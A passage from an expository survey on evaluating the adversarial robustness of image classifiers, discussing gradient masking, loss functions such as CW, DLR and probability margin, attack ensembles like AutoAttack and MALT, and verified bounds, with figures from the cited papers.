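BPDA with the identity function skips the whole process in the backward pass. It reduced PixelDefend's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 46% to 9%.

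Another remedy is to search over different variables. Defense-GAN replaces each image with the nearest one its generator can produce. An attacker can search over the generator's inputs, which limits the search to images that a perfect replacement step would leave unchanged. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples this way on MNIST, but the real replacement step was imperfect and altered them. They then used BPDA, which succeeded on 45% of the images, making Defense-GAN the one defence they broke only partly.

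### A distorted loss surface

Saturation is the case where a new objective is the right remedy. When the softmax output rounds to 1, the cross-entropy gradient vanishes but the CW gradient does not, as on the networks of Atzmon and Pang. A loss can also have gradients of a reasonable size everywhere and still have many small local maxima.

Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, introduced the penalty on differing logits that Xu and colleagues later tested. They reported 27.9% accuracy on ImageNet under white-box PGD, up from 1.5%. They also proposed clean logit pairing, which applies the penalty to pairs of clean images, and logit squeezing, which penalises large logits. Both methods take less computation and need no adversarial images.

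Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, trained networks with the cheaper methods and attacked 1,000 MNIST digits at epsilon = 0.3. SPSA, in the last column, is a gradient-free attack that estimates the slope from the loss at random nearby points:

| Training | PGD, 40 steps of 0.01 | PGD, 200 steps of 0.2 | The same with 10,000 restarts | SPSA, one run |
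|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% | 44.8% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% | 54.1% |
| PGD training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% | 92.9% |

The weaker PGD setting was the usual one for MNIST at the time, and it made both methods look useful. Using more and longer steps removed about half of their apparent robustness, and restarts removed nearly all the rest, while PGD training lost only seven points.

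An attack can need thousands of restarts to find an adversarial example. Histograms of the final loss show that, on some digits, only a few of 10,000 restarts reached a cross-entropy above −log(0.1), or 2.30, which guarantees a misclassification when there are ten classes. If one restart in 1,000 succeeds, 20 restarts miss the adversarial example 98% of the time. Mądry and colleagues had found tightly clustered losses on their own networks, so a wide spread between restarts is a reason to run many more.

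SPSA beat the weaker PGD setting by more than 16 points on both masked networks, which would have been a useful warning that this setting was missing adversarial examples. But SPSA was much weaker than the strongest PGD attack. An attack that doesn't use gradients still has to search the same uneven loss surface.

Switching to the CW loss is unlikely to fix this kind of distortion. Logit squeezing keeps the logits small, so rounding is not the cause, and any peaks in the logits appear in both losses. The switch may still help a little, as it did on the network that Xu and colleagues trained with adversarial logit pairing.

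The full method of Kannan and colleagues did better than the ones that need less computation. On MNIST it kept 88.9% accuracy under the strongest attack when the rest of the training used clean images, slightly more than adversarial training alone. But the accuracy of a network Kannan and colleagues had released for Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, fell from 31.8% to 3.6% when Mosbach and colleagues attacked it with more steps, larger steps and 100 restarts.

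### Robust in one ball and masked in another

Whether gradients are misleading can depend on the permitted perturbations as well as on the network. The MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained against PGD is robust in the L-infinity ball at epsilon = 0.3, but PGD greatly overestimated its robustness under a limit on Euclidean (L2) distance. A decision-based attack, which uses only the predicted class, revealed the overestimate.

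Mądry and colleagues suspected that the attack failed because of threshold filters that the network had learned in its first layer. In simplified form, such a filter computes max(0, x − 0.3) for a pixel value x. In the L-infinity ball, a black pixel can rise only to 0.3, so the filter's output stays at zero and the filter does protect the network.

Under a Euclidean limit of 2, the attacker can turn four black pixels white, because the square root of 4 · 1² is 2, and each of these pixels then easily passes the threshold. But the filter's derivative at a black pixel is zero, and PGD under a Euclidean limit moves pixels in proportion to the gradient, so it leaves them black. A random start hardly helps, because a change of length 2 spread over the 784 pixels of a digit is only about 0.07 per pixel. The CW loss fails too, because the zero derivative comes from the first layer.

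A decision-based attack starts at an image that the network already gets wrong and moves towards the original, rejecting any move that restores the correct answer. According to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, the best-known attack of this kind, the Boundary Attack, often finds perturbations about as small as the best white-box attacks do, but needs many more queries.

### A case from 2026: training by reinforcement learning

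Zou, Singelée and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, trained image classifiers by reinforcement learning. The network sampled a class at random from its own probabilities, or sometimes from all classes equally, and got a reward if the class was right. On CIFAR-10, a small network trained this way kept 55.77% accuracy under 250 steps of PGD with perturbations limited to a Euclidean norm of 7, compared with 5.00% for the same architecture with ordinary training.

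Their other tests show that most of this gain is masking. When they made adversarial images on the ordinary network and gave them to the reinforcement-trained one, its accuracy fell to 8.29%. Under L-infinity PGD at epsilon = 8/255, the reinforcement-trained network had an accuracy of 15.76%, compared with 13.35% for the ordinary one. Zou and colleagues accept that reinforcement learning alone makes adversarial examples harder to find but doesn't remove them.

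Their tables allow a stricter check, which they do not make. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates, so a change of at most 16/255 per coordinate has a Euclidean length of at most

16/255 · √3072 = 3.48

The L-infinity ball of radius 16/255 fits inside the Euclidean ball of radius 3.5. If both tables describe the same trained network, its robust accuracy in the Euclidean ball therefore cannot exceed the 4.18% that L-infinity PGD left in the smaller ball. Euclidean PGD left 65.52%, which would then be at least 61 points too high.

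Zou and colleagues attribute the failure of Euclidean PGD to gradients that are small and keep changing direction. Small gradients alone should not matter, because their Euclidean attack rescales every gradient to length 1. One possible cause is that the code sets a minimum for the length it divides by, as programs often do to avoid dividing by zero. A gradient much shorter than this minimum would produce almost no step, whereas its sign would still produce a full one. Repeating the attack with the CW loss would be a quick test, since the gradient of that loss doesn't shrink when the network is very confident.

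Combining reinforcement learning with adversarial training gave a result that is harder to dismiss. At 8/255, the combination kept 38.49% accuracy under L-infinity PGD, compared with 25.08% for ordinary adversarial training, and it led by about 13 points under Square Attack. But its Euclidean accuracy of 48.63% is clearly inflated by gradient masking, because images transferred from the ordinary adversarially trained network reduced it to 22.56%. Reinforcement learning also ran for 2,000 passes through the data instead of 100, which could account for some of the lead. On CIFAR-100, ordinary adversarial training was slightly ahead under APGD with cross-entropy. Some of the gain may be real, but nobody has yet reported an attack designed for these networks.

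### Warning signs

Athalye and colleagues and *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* list symptoms that should make an evaluator suspect the gradients, and several are the same checks that expose a bug in the attack. The table includes most of them, along with two that follow from comparing the losses:

| Sign | Why it is suspicious | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| One step beats many | The longer attack has probably stuck at a poor local maximum. | Whether the steps add up to enough distance, then longer steps |
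| A black-box attack beats a white-box one | An attacker with the weights can also run every black-box attack. | The images on which only the black-box attack succeeds |
| Accuracy stays above zero at a huge epsilon | At half the pixel range, any image can become the same grey. At the full range, it can become a picture of something else. | Accuracy plotted against epsilon until it reaches zero |
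| Accuracy rises with epsilon | The larger ball contains every adversarial example in the smaller one. | The step size at each epsilon |
| CE-PGD and CW-PGD disagree widely | On typical adversarially trained networks they differ by a point or so. | The size of the logits |
| Many gradient entries are exactly zero | Few pixels have no effect at all on the output. | Rounding in the softmax, then layers that round or cut off values |
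| Random noise finds examples that PGD misses | A search guided by gradients should beat a blind one. | The gradient at the images concerned |

A discrepancy between attacks is more informative when it is large. Even on the PGD-trained network in the logit-pairing experiment, SPSA beat the weaker PGD setting by 2.3 points, and longer PGD steps were enough to close the gap.

Passing every check is only weak evidence of robustness. On one network by Wang and Zhang, the cross-entropy and Carlini-Wagner losses gave nearly the same robust accuracy, and both figures were far too high. Failing a check doesn't prove that a defence is weak, either. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* advises against following its checklist blindly and notes that some of the strongest defences known in 2019 did not meet every item.

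### Attacks built for one defence

An adaptive attack is designed after the defence is complete, with full knowledge of how it works. By 2020 nearly every new defence paper included one. Tramèr and colleagues still defeated all thirteen defences they selected from recent leading conferences, using only techniques that others had already published. A common fault in the papers' own evaluations was to reuse an attack that had broken an earlier defence without considering how the new defence differed.

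Against one of the thirteen defences, by Roth and colleagues, an attacker must both cause a misclassification and avoid detection. The defence adds random noise to an image and rejects it if the logits change in an unusual way. It can detect PGD images, because the network tends to be abnormally confident on them, and images from the original Carlini-Wagner attack, because they lie so close to the decision boundary that noise moves them back across it. Roth and colleagues also tried an attack that averaged over the noise, but this didn't help much because the attack still maximised the wrong quantity.

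Tramèr and colleagues kept the PGD loop but changed the objective. They chose a clean image from another class and minimised the squared distance between its logits and the attacked image's. The attacked image looks ordinary to the detector because its logits resemble those of a clean image. The detector's inventors had reported detecting 71.4% of attacks on CIFAR-10 at epsilon = 8/255. At the same epsilon, the new attack always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught 17%. When Tramèr and colleagues also averaged over the noise, the detector caught none.

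A loss is consistent if a higher value always means a stronger attack. For a plain classifier, the CW loss is closer to consistent than cross-entropy is. For a classifier with a detector, neither loss is consistent, because both can keep rising while the image becomes easier to detect.

Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, since no single strategy would have defeated all thirteen defences. The result of an adaptive attack therefore depends on the attacker's skill and patience, which makes it hard to compare defences attacked by different people. A fixed set of attacks makes comparison easier, and Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test for that purpose, without claiming that it is the strongest possible attack. The k-winners-take-all results suggest how much accuracy can remain after such a test. Square Attack was enough to expose the defence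 but left 20% accuracy on one network, whereas an attack designed for the defence left almost none on another.

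## Stronger objectives and attack ensembles built on the same loop

In *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, Croce and Hein left the CW loss out of AutoAttack and used their own loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), instead. The CW loss had outperformed cross-entropy on most of their networks, but they objected that it still depends on the scale of the logits.

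### A loss that ignores the scale of the logits

The DLR loss divides the CW loss by another difference between logits:

DLR(x, y) = −(z_y − largest wrong logit) / (z_(1) − z_(3))

Here z_(1) and z_(3) are the largest and the third-largest of all the logits, including the true class's. Take logits of (5, 4, 1), with the first class the true one:

−(5 − 4) / (5 − 1) = −0.25

Multiplying the logits by ten gives (50, 40, 10), and the DLR loss is still −(50 − 40)/(50 − 10) = −0.25. The same scaling changes the CW loss from −1 to −10 and the cross-entropy from 0.33 to 0.00005. Adding the same number to every logit also leaves the DLR loss unchanged, because both differences stay the same. Like the CW loss, DLR is positive only if the network is wrong. For a correctly classified image, it lies between −1 and 0.

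Scale invariance on its own does little for an attack that uses sign steps, because taking the sign already discards the size of the CW gradient. The two attacks behave differently because DLR also involves the third-largest logit. Let r be the runner-up and s the class in third place. While the image is correctly classified, the DLR gradient points in the direction of

(z_y − z_s) · grad z_r − (z_r − z_s) · grad z_y − (z_y − z_r) · grad z_s

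For logits of (5, 4, 1), the three weights are 4 on the runner-up, −3 on the true class and −1 on the third class. The attack raises the runner-up and lowers the true class, as CW-PGD does, but it also lowers the third class. If the logits are (5, 1.1, 1), the weights become 4, −0.1 and −3.9. The attack then mainly separates the two wrong classes and puts little weight on lowering the true one, which seems a poor use of a step.

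In Croce and Hein's comparison on 43 networks, the CW loss was up to 21 points worse than DLR on a single network and never more than 5 points better. The averages were much closer. PGD with momentum and a step size of epsilon/4 left 50.42% accuracy with the CW loss and 50.47% with DLR, while APGD (the version that sets its own step size) left 49.46% and 48.53%. DLR's advantage is that its worst failures are milder, but it can still be weaker than cross-entropy. On the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, APGD with DLR and five restarts left 46.03% accuracy, while a single run with cross-entropy left 44.75%.

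### One run for each wrong class

DLR has the same habit as the CW loss of pursuing whichever wrong class is ahead at the moment, even if the ball contains no image of that class. The cure is to aim a separate run at each wrong class t. Croce and Hein's targeted version of the loss is

−(z_y − z_t) / (z_(1) − (z_(3) + z_(4))/2)

If the denominator were still z_(1) − z_(3), the loss would equal −1 wherever the true class ranked first and t ranked third, and its gradient there would be zero. The changed denominator avoids this, but it requires at least four classes.

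The targeted attack made one run at each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes. Outside MNIST, it left lower accuracy than untargeted DLR on 35 of 36 networks, the exception being the k-winners-take-all network. Six of the 36 were tested under a Euclidean limit instead of in the L-infinity ball. The difference was 1.75 points on Mądry's network and 11.67 on the feature-scattering network, where accuracy fell from 48.96% to 37.29%. Part of the gain comes from extra computation, since the targeted attack had nine runs and the untargeted one had five. On MNIST, the untargeted attack did better on six of nine networks.

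Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019) had already made the comparison with equal compute in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*. Their MultiTargeted attack maximises z_t − z_y for one wrong class t and switches to the next wrong class at each restart. If the logits are linear inside the box, this difference has a constant gradient there, so PGD reaches the best corner from any start. The CW loss is the largest of several such differences, so it can have local maxima at several corners, and which one PGD reaches depends on the starting point.

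Gowal and colleagues prove that, for a locally linear network, one run aimed at each wrong class will find an adversarial example if one exists. Ordinary PGD has no such guarantee. On a million random linear classifiers with three classes, two runs of ordinary PGD found an adversarial example in 96.16% of the cases where one existed, and in 92.39% of the cases where only one wrong class was within reach. Ordinary PGD is therefore weakest on the networks people most want to measure, because a robust network leaves few wrong classes within reach.

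Real networks are not linear, and the results depend on how close they come. Both attacks got 180,000 gradient calculations per image on CIFAR-10 and 1.8 million on MNIST:

| Network | Ordinary PGD | MultiTargeted |
|---|---|---|
| PGD training, CIFAR-10 | 44.51% | 44.05% |
| TRADES, CIFAR-10 | 53.70% | 53.07% |
| PGD training, MNIST | 88.21% | 88.43% |

Gowal and colleagues tuned ordinary PGD by grid search but kept MultiTargeted at one fixed setting, so the comparison, if anything, favours ordinary PGD. Both attacks could use the Adam optimiser instead of the plain gradient sign. They found that the MNIST network is far from linear near the data, which would explain why many random starts helped more there than many targets. On ImageNet, ordinary PGD made two published ResNet-152 networks, one with extra "denoising" blocks, look different in robustness, but they were equally robust under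 MultiTargeted.

On ImageNet, attacking every wrong class would take 99,900 gradient calculations per image at 100 steps each. Gao and colleagues reduce this number by attacking only a few of the highest-scoring wrong classes, one after another, and stopping at the first success. They report results comparable to AutoAttack's in 3% of the time. They also compared seven ways of rescaling the logits in a targeted attack, including the one in targeted DLR, and fooled the most images with the plain difference z_t − z_y. This is the expected result if the sign step already removes the effect of scale.

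### Two more losses

The targeted CW loss, used to make the network give one particular wrong answer, compares the target class with the highest-scoring other class. Lin, Lucas and colleagues (2022) noticed in *Constrained Gradient Descent* that two other classes can alternate as the highest, with one rising as the attack pushes the other down, so that the target never gets ahead. On one defended CIFAR-10 network, 226 of 512 images had some epsilon at which the prediction switched to the same class at least ten times.

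Their minimal-difference loss, which the attacker minimises, adds up every lead over the target:

sum over i of max(0, z_i + delta − z_t)

If the target has a logit of 2 and the other classes have 3, 2.9 and 1, the CW loss pushes down only the first of these. The new loss pushes down the first two together and ignores the last. With Auto-PGD it found 0.5% to 12.3% more adversarial examples than the other losses, depending on the dataset and network. (Delta is there to break ties, but its value of 10^−15 disappears when a program adds it to an ordinary logit in 32-bit arithmetic.)

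These gains are for targeted attacks and do not carry over directly to robust accuracy. When the model's prediction alternates between two classes, at least one of them is wrong, so an untargeted evaluation has already counted the image as a failure.

Lin and colleagues then remove the clipping step from the loop. Their constrained gradient descent lets the image leave the ball and adds a penalty equal to the squared distance by which each coordinate exceeds its limit. The penalty's weight increases until the image is back inside. The method found another 0.3% to 1.3% of adversarial examples in 11% to 19% less time, and an untargeted variant beat the best earlier attack on CIFAR-10 by 0.3% to 2%. However, they tuned the attack's starting threshold separately for each defence, which is the kind of tuning Auto-PGD was meant to make unnecessary.

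Xu and colleagues deal with logit scale differently. A network's last layer computes each logit as the dot product of a feature vector and a weight vector for that class, plus a constant. Their scale-invariant PGD keeps only the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, multiplies it by a fixed number and applies cross-entropy to the result. When they multiplied a TRADES network's logits by factors from 0.001 to 1,000, accuracy changed markedly under ordinary PGD but stayed steady under their attack. They report that their attack outperformed existing ones on several defences.

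However, the network predicts the class with the largest logit, which depends on the length of the class's weight vector as well as the cosine. Suppose two classes have cosines of 0.6 and 0.4 and weight vectors of length 1 and 2. The second class has the larger logit, in the ratio 0.8 to 0.6, but the attack ranks the first class higher. Scale invariance therefore weakens the direct link to misclassification that made the CW loss attractive.

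### What AutoAttack runs

No single loss was the best on every network, so Croce and Hein combined several attacks and fixed all the settings. An image counts as robust only if all four parts of AutoAttack fail on it. Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, counted the forward and backward passes that each part needs for an image that survives to the end:

| Part | Settings | Forward | Backward |
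|---|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | 1 run of 100 steps | 100 | 100 |
| APGD with targeted DLR | 9 targets, 100 steps each | 900 | 900 |
| FAB, targeted | 9 targets, 100 steps each | 1,827 | 900 |
| Square Attack | 1 run of 5,000 queries | 5,000 | 0 |
| Total | | 7,827 | 1,900 |

FAB, the fast adaptive boundary attack, looks for the smallest change that causes an error instead of searching a ball of fixed size. It repeatedly treats the boundary between the true class and the target class as flat and moves towards the nearest point on it. Square Attack, the gradient-free part of the ensemble, takes just over half of all the passes. In practice the ensemble needs fewer passes, because the first attack succeeds on most images when the network is weak, and the later attacks skip those images.

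For networks with randomized outputs, Croce and Hein average 20 gradients per step and return to untargeted losses. They leave out FAB because its adversarial examples lie so close to the decision boundary that a little noise stops them from being misclassified.

The point of mixing attacks is visible in the results of the separate parts on CIFAR-10:

| Network | Published | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | AutoAttack |
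|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| Feature scattering | 60.6% | 64.42% | 37.29% | 38.48% | 59.12% | 36.64% |
| Pang, without adversarial training | 31.4% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |
| k-winners-take-all | 52.4% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |

Every attack in the ensemble except targeted DLR fails badly on at least one network. FAB did not change any of the k-winners-take-all network's correct classifications. The cross-entropy attack overestimated the robust accuracy of Pang's network by 89 points. Targeted DLR was never more than 12 points worse than the best of the four attacks, so it is the obvious choice for someone who can run only one.

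Croce and Hein ran the suite on 49 deterministic networks from published defence papers. They measured lower accuracy than the papers had reported for every network but one, where their figure was 0.03 points higher. Accuracy was more than 10 points below the published figure for thirteen networks, and more than 30 points below for eight of those. The drop was three points for Mądry's network and 24 for the feature-scattering network. Croce and Hein did not adapt the attacks to any of the defences, so the developers could have avoided many of the inflated figures if they had had a standard program to run.

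### What a fixed suite can miss

A public test with fixed settings makes it easy to fit a defence to the test, deliberately or not. A developer who trains twenty variants of a defence, runs AutoAttack on each and publishes the best has partly selected for weaknesses that AutoAttack misses. Someone who wanted to evade AutoAttack would know that it tries only nine target classes and makes only 5,000 gradient-free queries.

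AutoAttack misses some adversarial examples. Melamed and colleagues show ImageNet images on which AutoAttack failed but a run targeting the class with the 18th or the 52nd highest logit succeeded. On Mądry's MNIST network, AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 88.50%. The year before, tuned PGD with 1,800 restarts had reduced accuracy to 88.21% on what appears to be the same network, since both papers quote the same previously published accuracy for it, 89.62%.

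Croce and Hein can fairly say that they offered AutoAttack only as a minimum test. But RobustBench, the standard public leaderboard, ranks networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack. Ranking networks this way means using a minimum test as a measurement of robustness.

In *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024) attacked ten leading CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench at epsilon = 8/255. The best had 71.10% accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.27% clean accuracy. The best CIFAR-10 network in Croce and Hein's 2020 evaluation had 59.53% accuracy under attack at the same epsilon. New entries keep arriving, so the current record may be higher than 71.10%.

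Xie and colleagues then combined 17 attacks. On nine of the ten networks, the combination lowered accuracy only 0.07 to 0.18 points further than AutoAttack did. On the tenth, which they label "Mixing", it lowered accuracy a further 0.99 points, from 68.06% to 67.07%, which moved the network from third place to fifth. Mixing had already shown one of the usual warning signs, because its accuracy under PGD was 5.4 points higher with cross-entropy than with the CW loss. On the other nine networks, that gap was about two points at most.

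### Cheaper attacks with nearly the same result

AutoAttack is slow, and most work since has tried to match it with less computation. One of the simplest ideas is to change the loss during the run. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) splits one PGD run into two or three stages with different losses. Combining cross-entropy with the CW loss lowered robust accuracy by 1.05 points on average, and combining cross-entropy with DLR lowered it by 1.39. Xie also found that alternating losses made PGD stronger on the leading CIFAR-10 network, where robust accuracy was 71.15%, compared with 71.94% for the CW loss alone.

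The probability-margin attack of Xie and colleagues maximises p_r − p_y, the gap between the probabilities of the runner-up and the true class. Carlini and Wagner had earlier found that an attack on the gap in probabilities failed more than half the time, but on 29 leaderboard networks this loss left accuracy 0.03 to 1.56 points lower than the best of cross-entropy, CW and DLR in the same PGD loop. The advantage was largest on ImageNet.

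The gradients show what it does. The CW loss equals log p_r − log p_y, so its gradient gives equal weight to raising log p_r and lowering log p_y. The gradient of the probability margin is

p_r · grad(log p_r) − p_y · grad(log p_y)

While the network still gives the true class a fairly high probability, the second term dominates and the attack behaves more like CE-PGD, which keeps several wrong classes as possible targets. Near the boundary, the two probabilities are almost equal and the attack turns into CW-PGD, which focuses on one wrong class.

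This is consistent with Carlini and Wagner, because the probability margin's gradient still vanishes when p_y rounds to 1. The networks at the top of RobustBench are adversarially trained and seldom that confident, but a network with a new defence might be. The probability margin would probably do very badly on a network like Atzmon's, so it should supplement, not replace, a loss computed from logits.

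The full attack runs for 100 steps in two stages. For the first 25 steps it only raises p_r or only lowers p_y, and for the rest it uses the difference. In each stage the step size shrinks smoothly from 2 · epsilon to zero. Xie and colleagues report that the attack comes close to AutoAttack in 3% of the time. They say it beat AutoAttack on three CIFAR-10 networks, though their table shows two wins and a tie. Adding a targeted APGD attack gave lower accuracy than AutoAttack on all 29 networks, by 0.02 to 0.15 points, in a quarter of the time.

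MALT (Melamed et al.) keeps APGD and the targeted DLR loss and changes only the choice of target classes. AutoAttack targets the nine wrong classes with the highest logits, but a class with a much lower logit can need a smaller perturbation if its logit rises quickly relative to the true class's. Suppose one wrong class trails the true class by 2, and the gradient of that difference has an L1 norm of 40. To first order, the attacker needs an epsilon of 2/40 = 0.05. Another class trails by 5 with a norm of 200, and needs only 5/200 = 0.025. At epsilon = 8/255, about 0.031, the attacker can reach only the second class.

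MALT ranks the 100 highest-scoring wrong classes by this kind of ratio and attacks the best nine. Melamed and colleagues derive the ratio for Euclidean distance, using the Euclidean norm, but the L-infinity ball requires the L1 norm. On four CIFAR-100 networks and five ImageNet networks, MALT left accuracy between 0 and 0.07 points below AutoAttack's, and ran about 3.5 times as fast on CIFAR-100 and five times as fast on ImageNet. A difference of 0.07 points on CIFAR-100 is seven images out of 10,000. On CIFAR-10, MALT could not add any targets because there are only nine wrong classes.

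All these comparisons were run by the people who invented the attacks. *AttackBench* criticizes the practice of showing that each new attack beats its predecessors in its own set-up, with different settings and numbers of passes through the network. It tested more than 100 implementations in over 800 configurations under common conditions, and only very few outperformed the rest. The speed claims are still believable, because anyone can count the passes. The claims to be stronger than AutoAttack rest on a handful of images per network, and on networks that did not mask their gradients.

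### An attack beside a proof

The attacks described so far can only lower the upper bound on a network's worst-case accuracy. A verifier instead computes limits on the logits that hold for every point in the ball around an image. If these limits prove that the true class always has the highest logit, no attack within the ball can succeed on that image. The share of test images with such a proof is a lower bound on worst-case accuracy.

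The simplest verifiers pass ranges through the network instead of single numbers, and these ranges are often too wide. Suppose the true class's lead is 0.5 + a − b, where a and b are two hidden units that both copy the same pixel, and the ball lets that pixel vary from 0.2 to 0.8. The lead is always 0.5, but a verifier that treats a and b as independent has to allow for a = 0.2 and b = 0.8, which gives −0.1, so it cannot prove the image is safe.

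For one MNIST network, the two bounds on worst-case accuracy are close. Zhang and colleagues trained it in 2020 to make as much of its accuracy as possible provable by a verifier, and reported a verified accuracy of 93.32% at epsilon = 0.3. Croce and Hein measured an accuracy of 93.96% under AutoAttack. The true value lies between these figures, which differ by 64 of the 10,000 test images. Each of those 64 images either has an adversarial example that AutoAttack missed or is robust but the verifier could not prove it.

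On the same network, a single attack overestimated robust accuracy even without gradient masking. APGD with cross-entropy left 95.32% accuracy, which is 200 images above the verified bound, and the rest of AutoAttack broke 136 of those images. Square Attack alone left 93.97%, so it accounts for nearly all of that drop. The verified bound guarantees that a fifth attack could break at most 64 more images, whereas the attack results alone could not rule out hundreds more.

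Bounds this tight are unusual. Croce and Hein noted in 2020 that provably robust networks could not yet compete with adversarially trained ones on CIFAR-10 at large epsilons. A verifier may be able to prove very little about a network trained only against PGD, leaving the accuracy measured under attack as an upper bound on robust accuracy with no useful lower bound.
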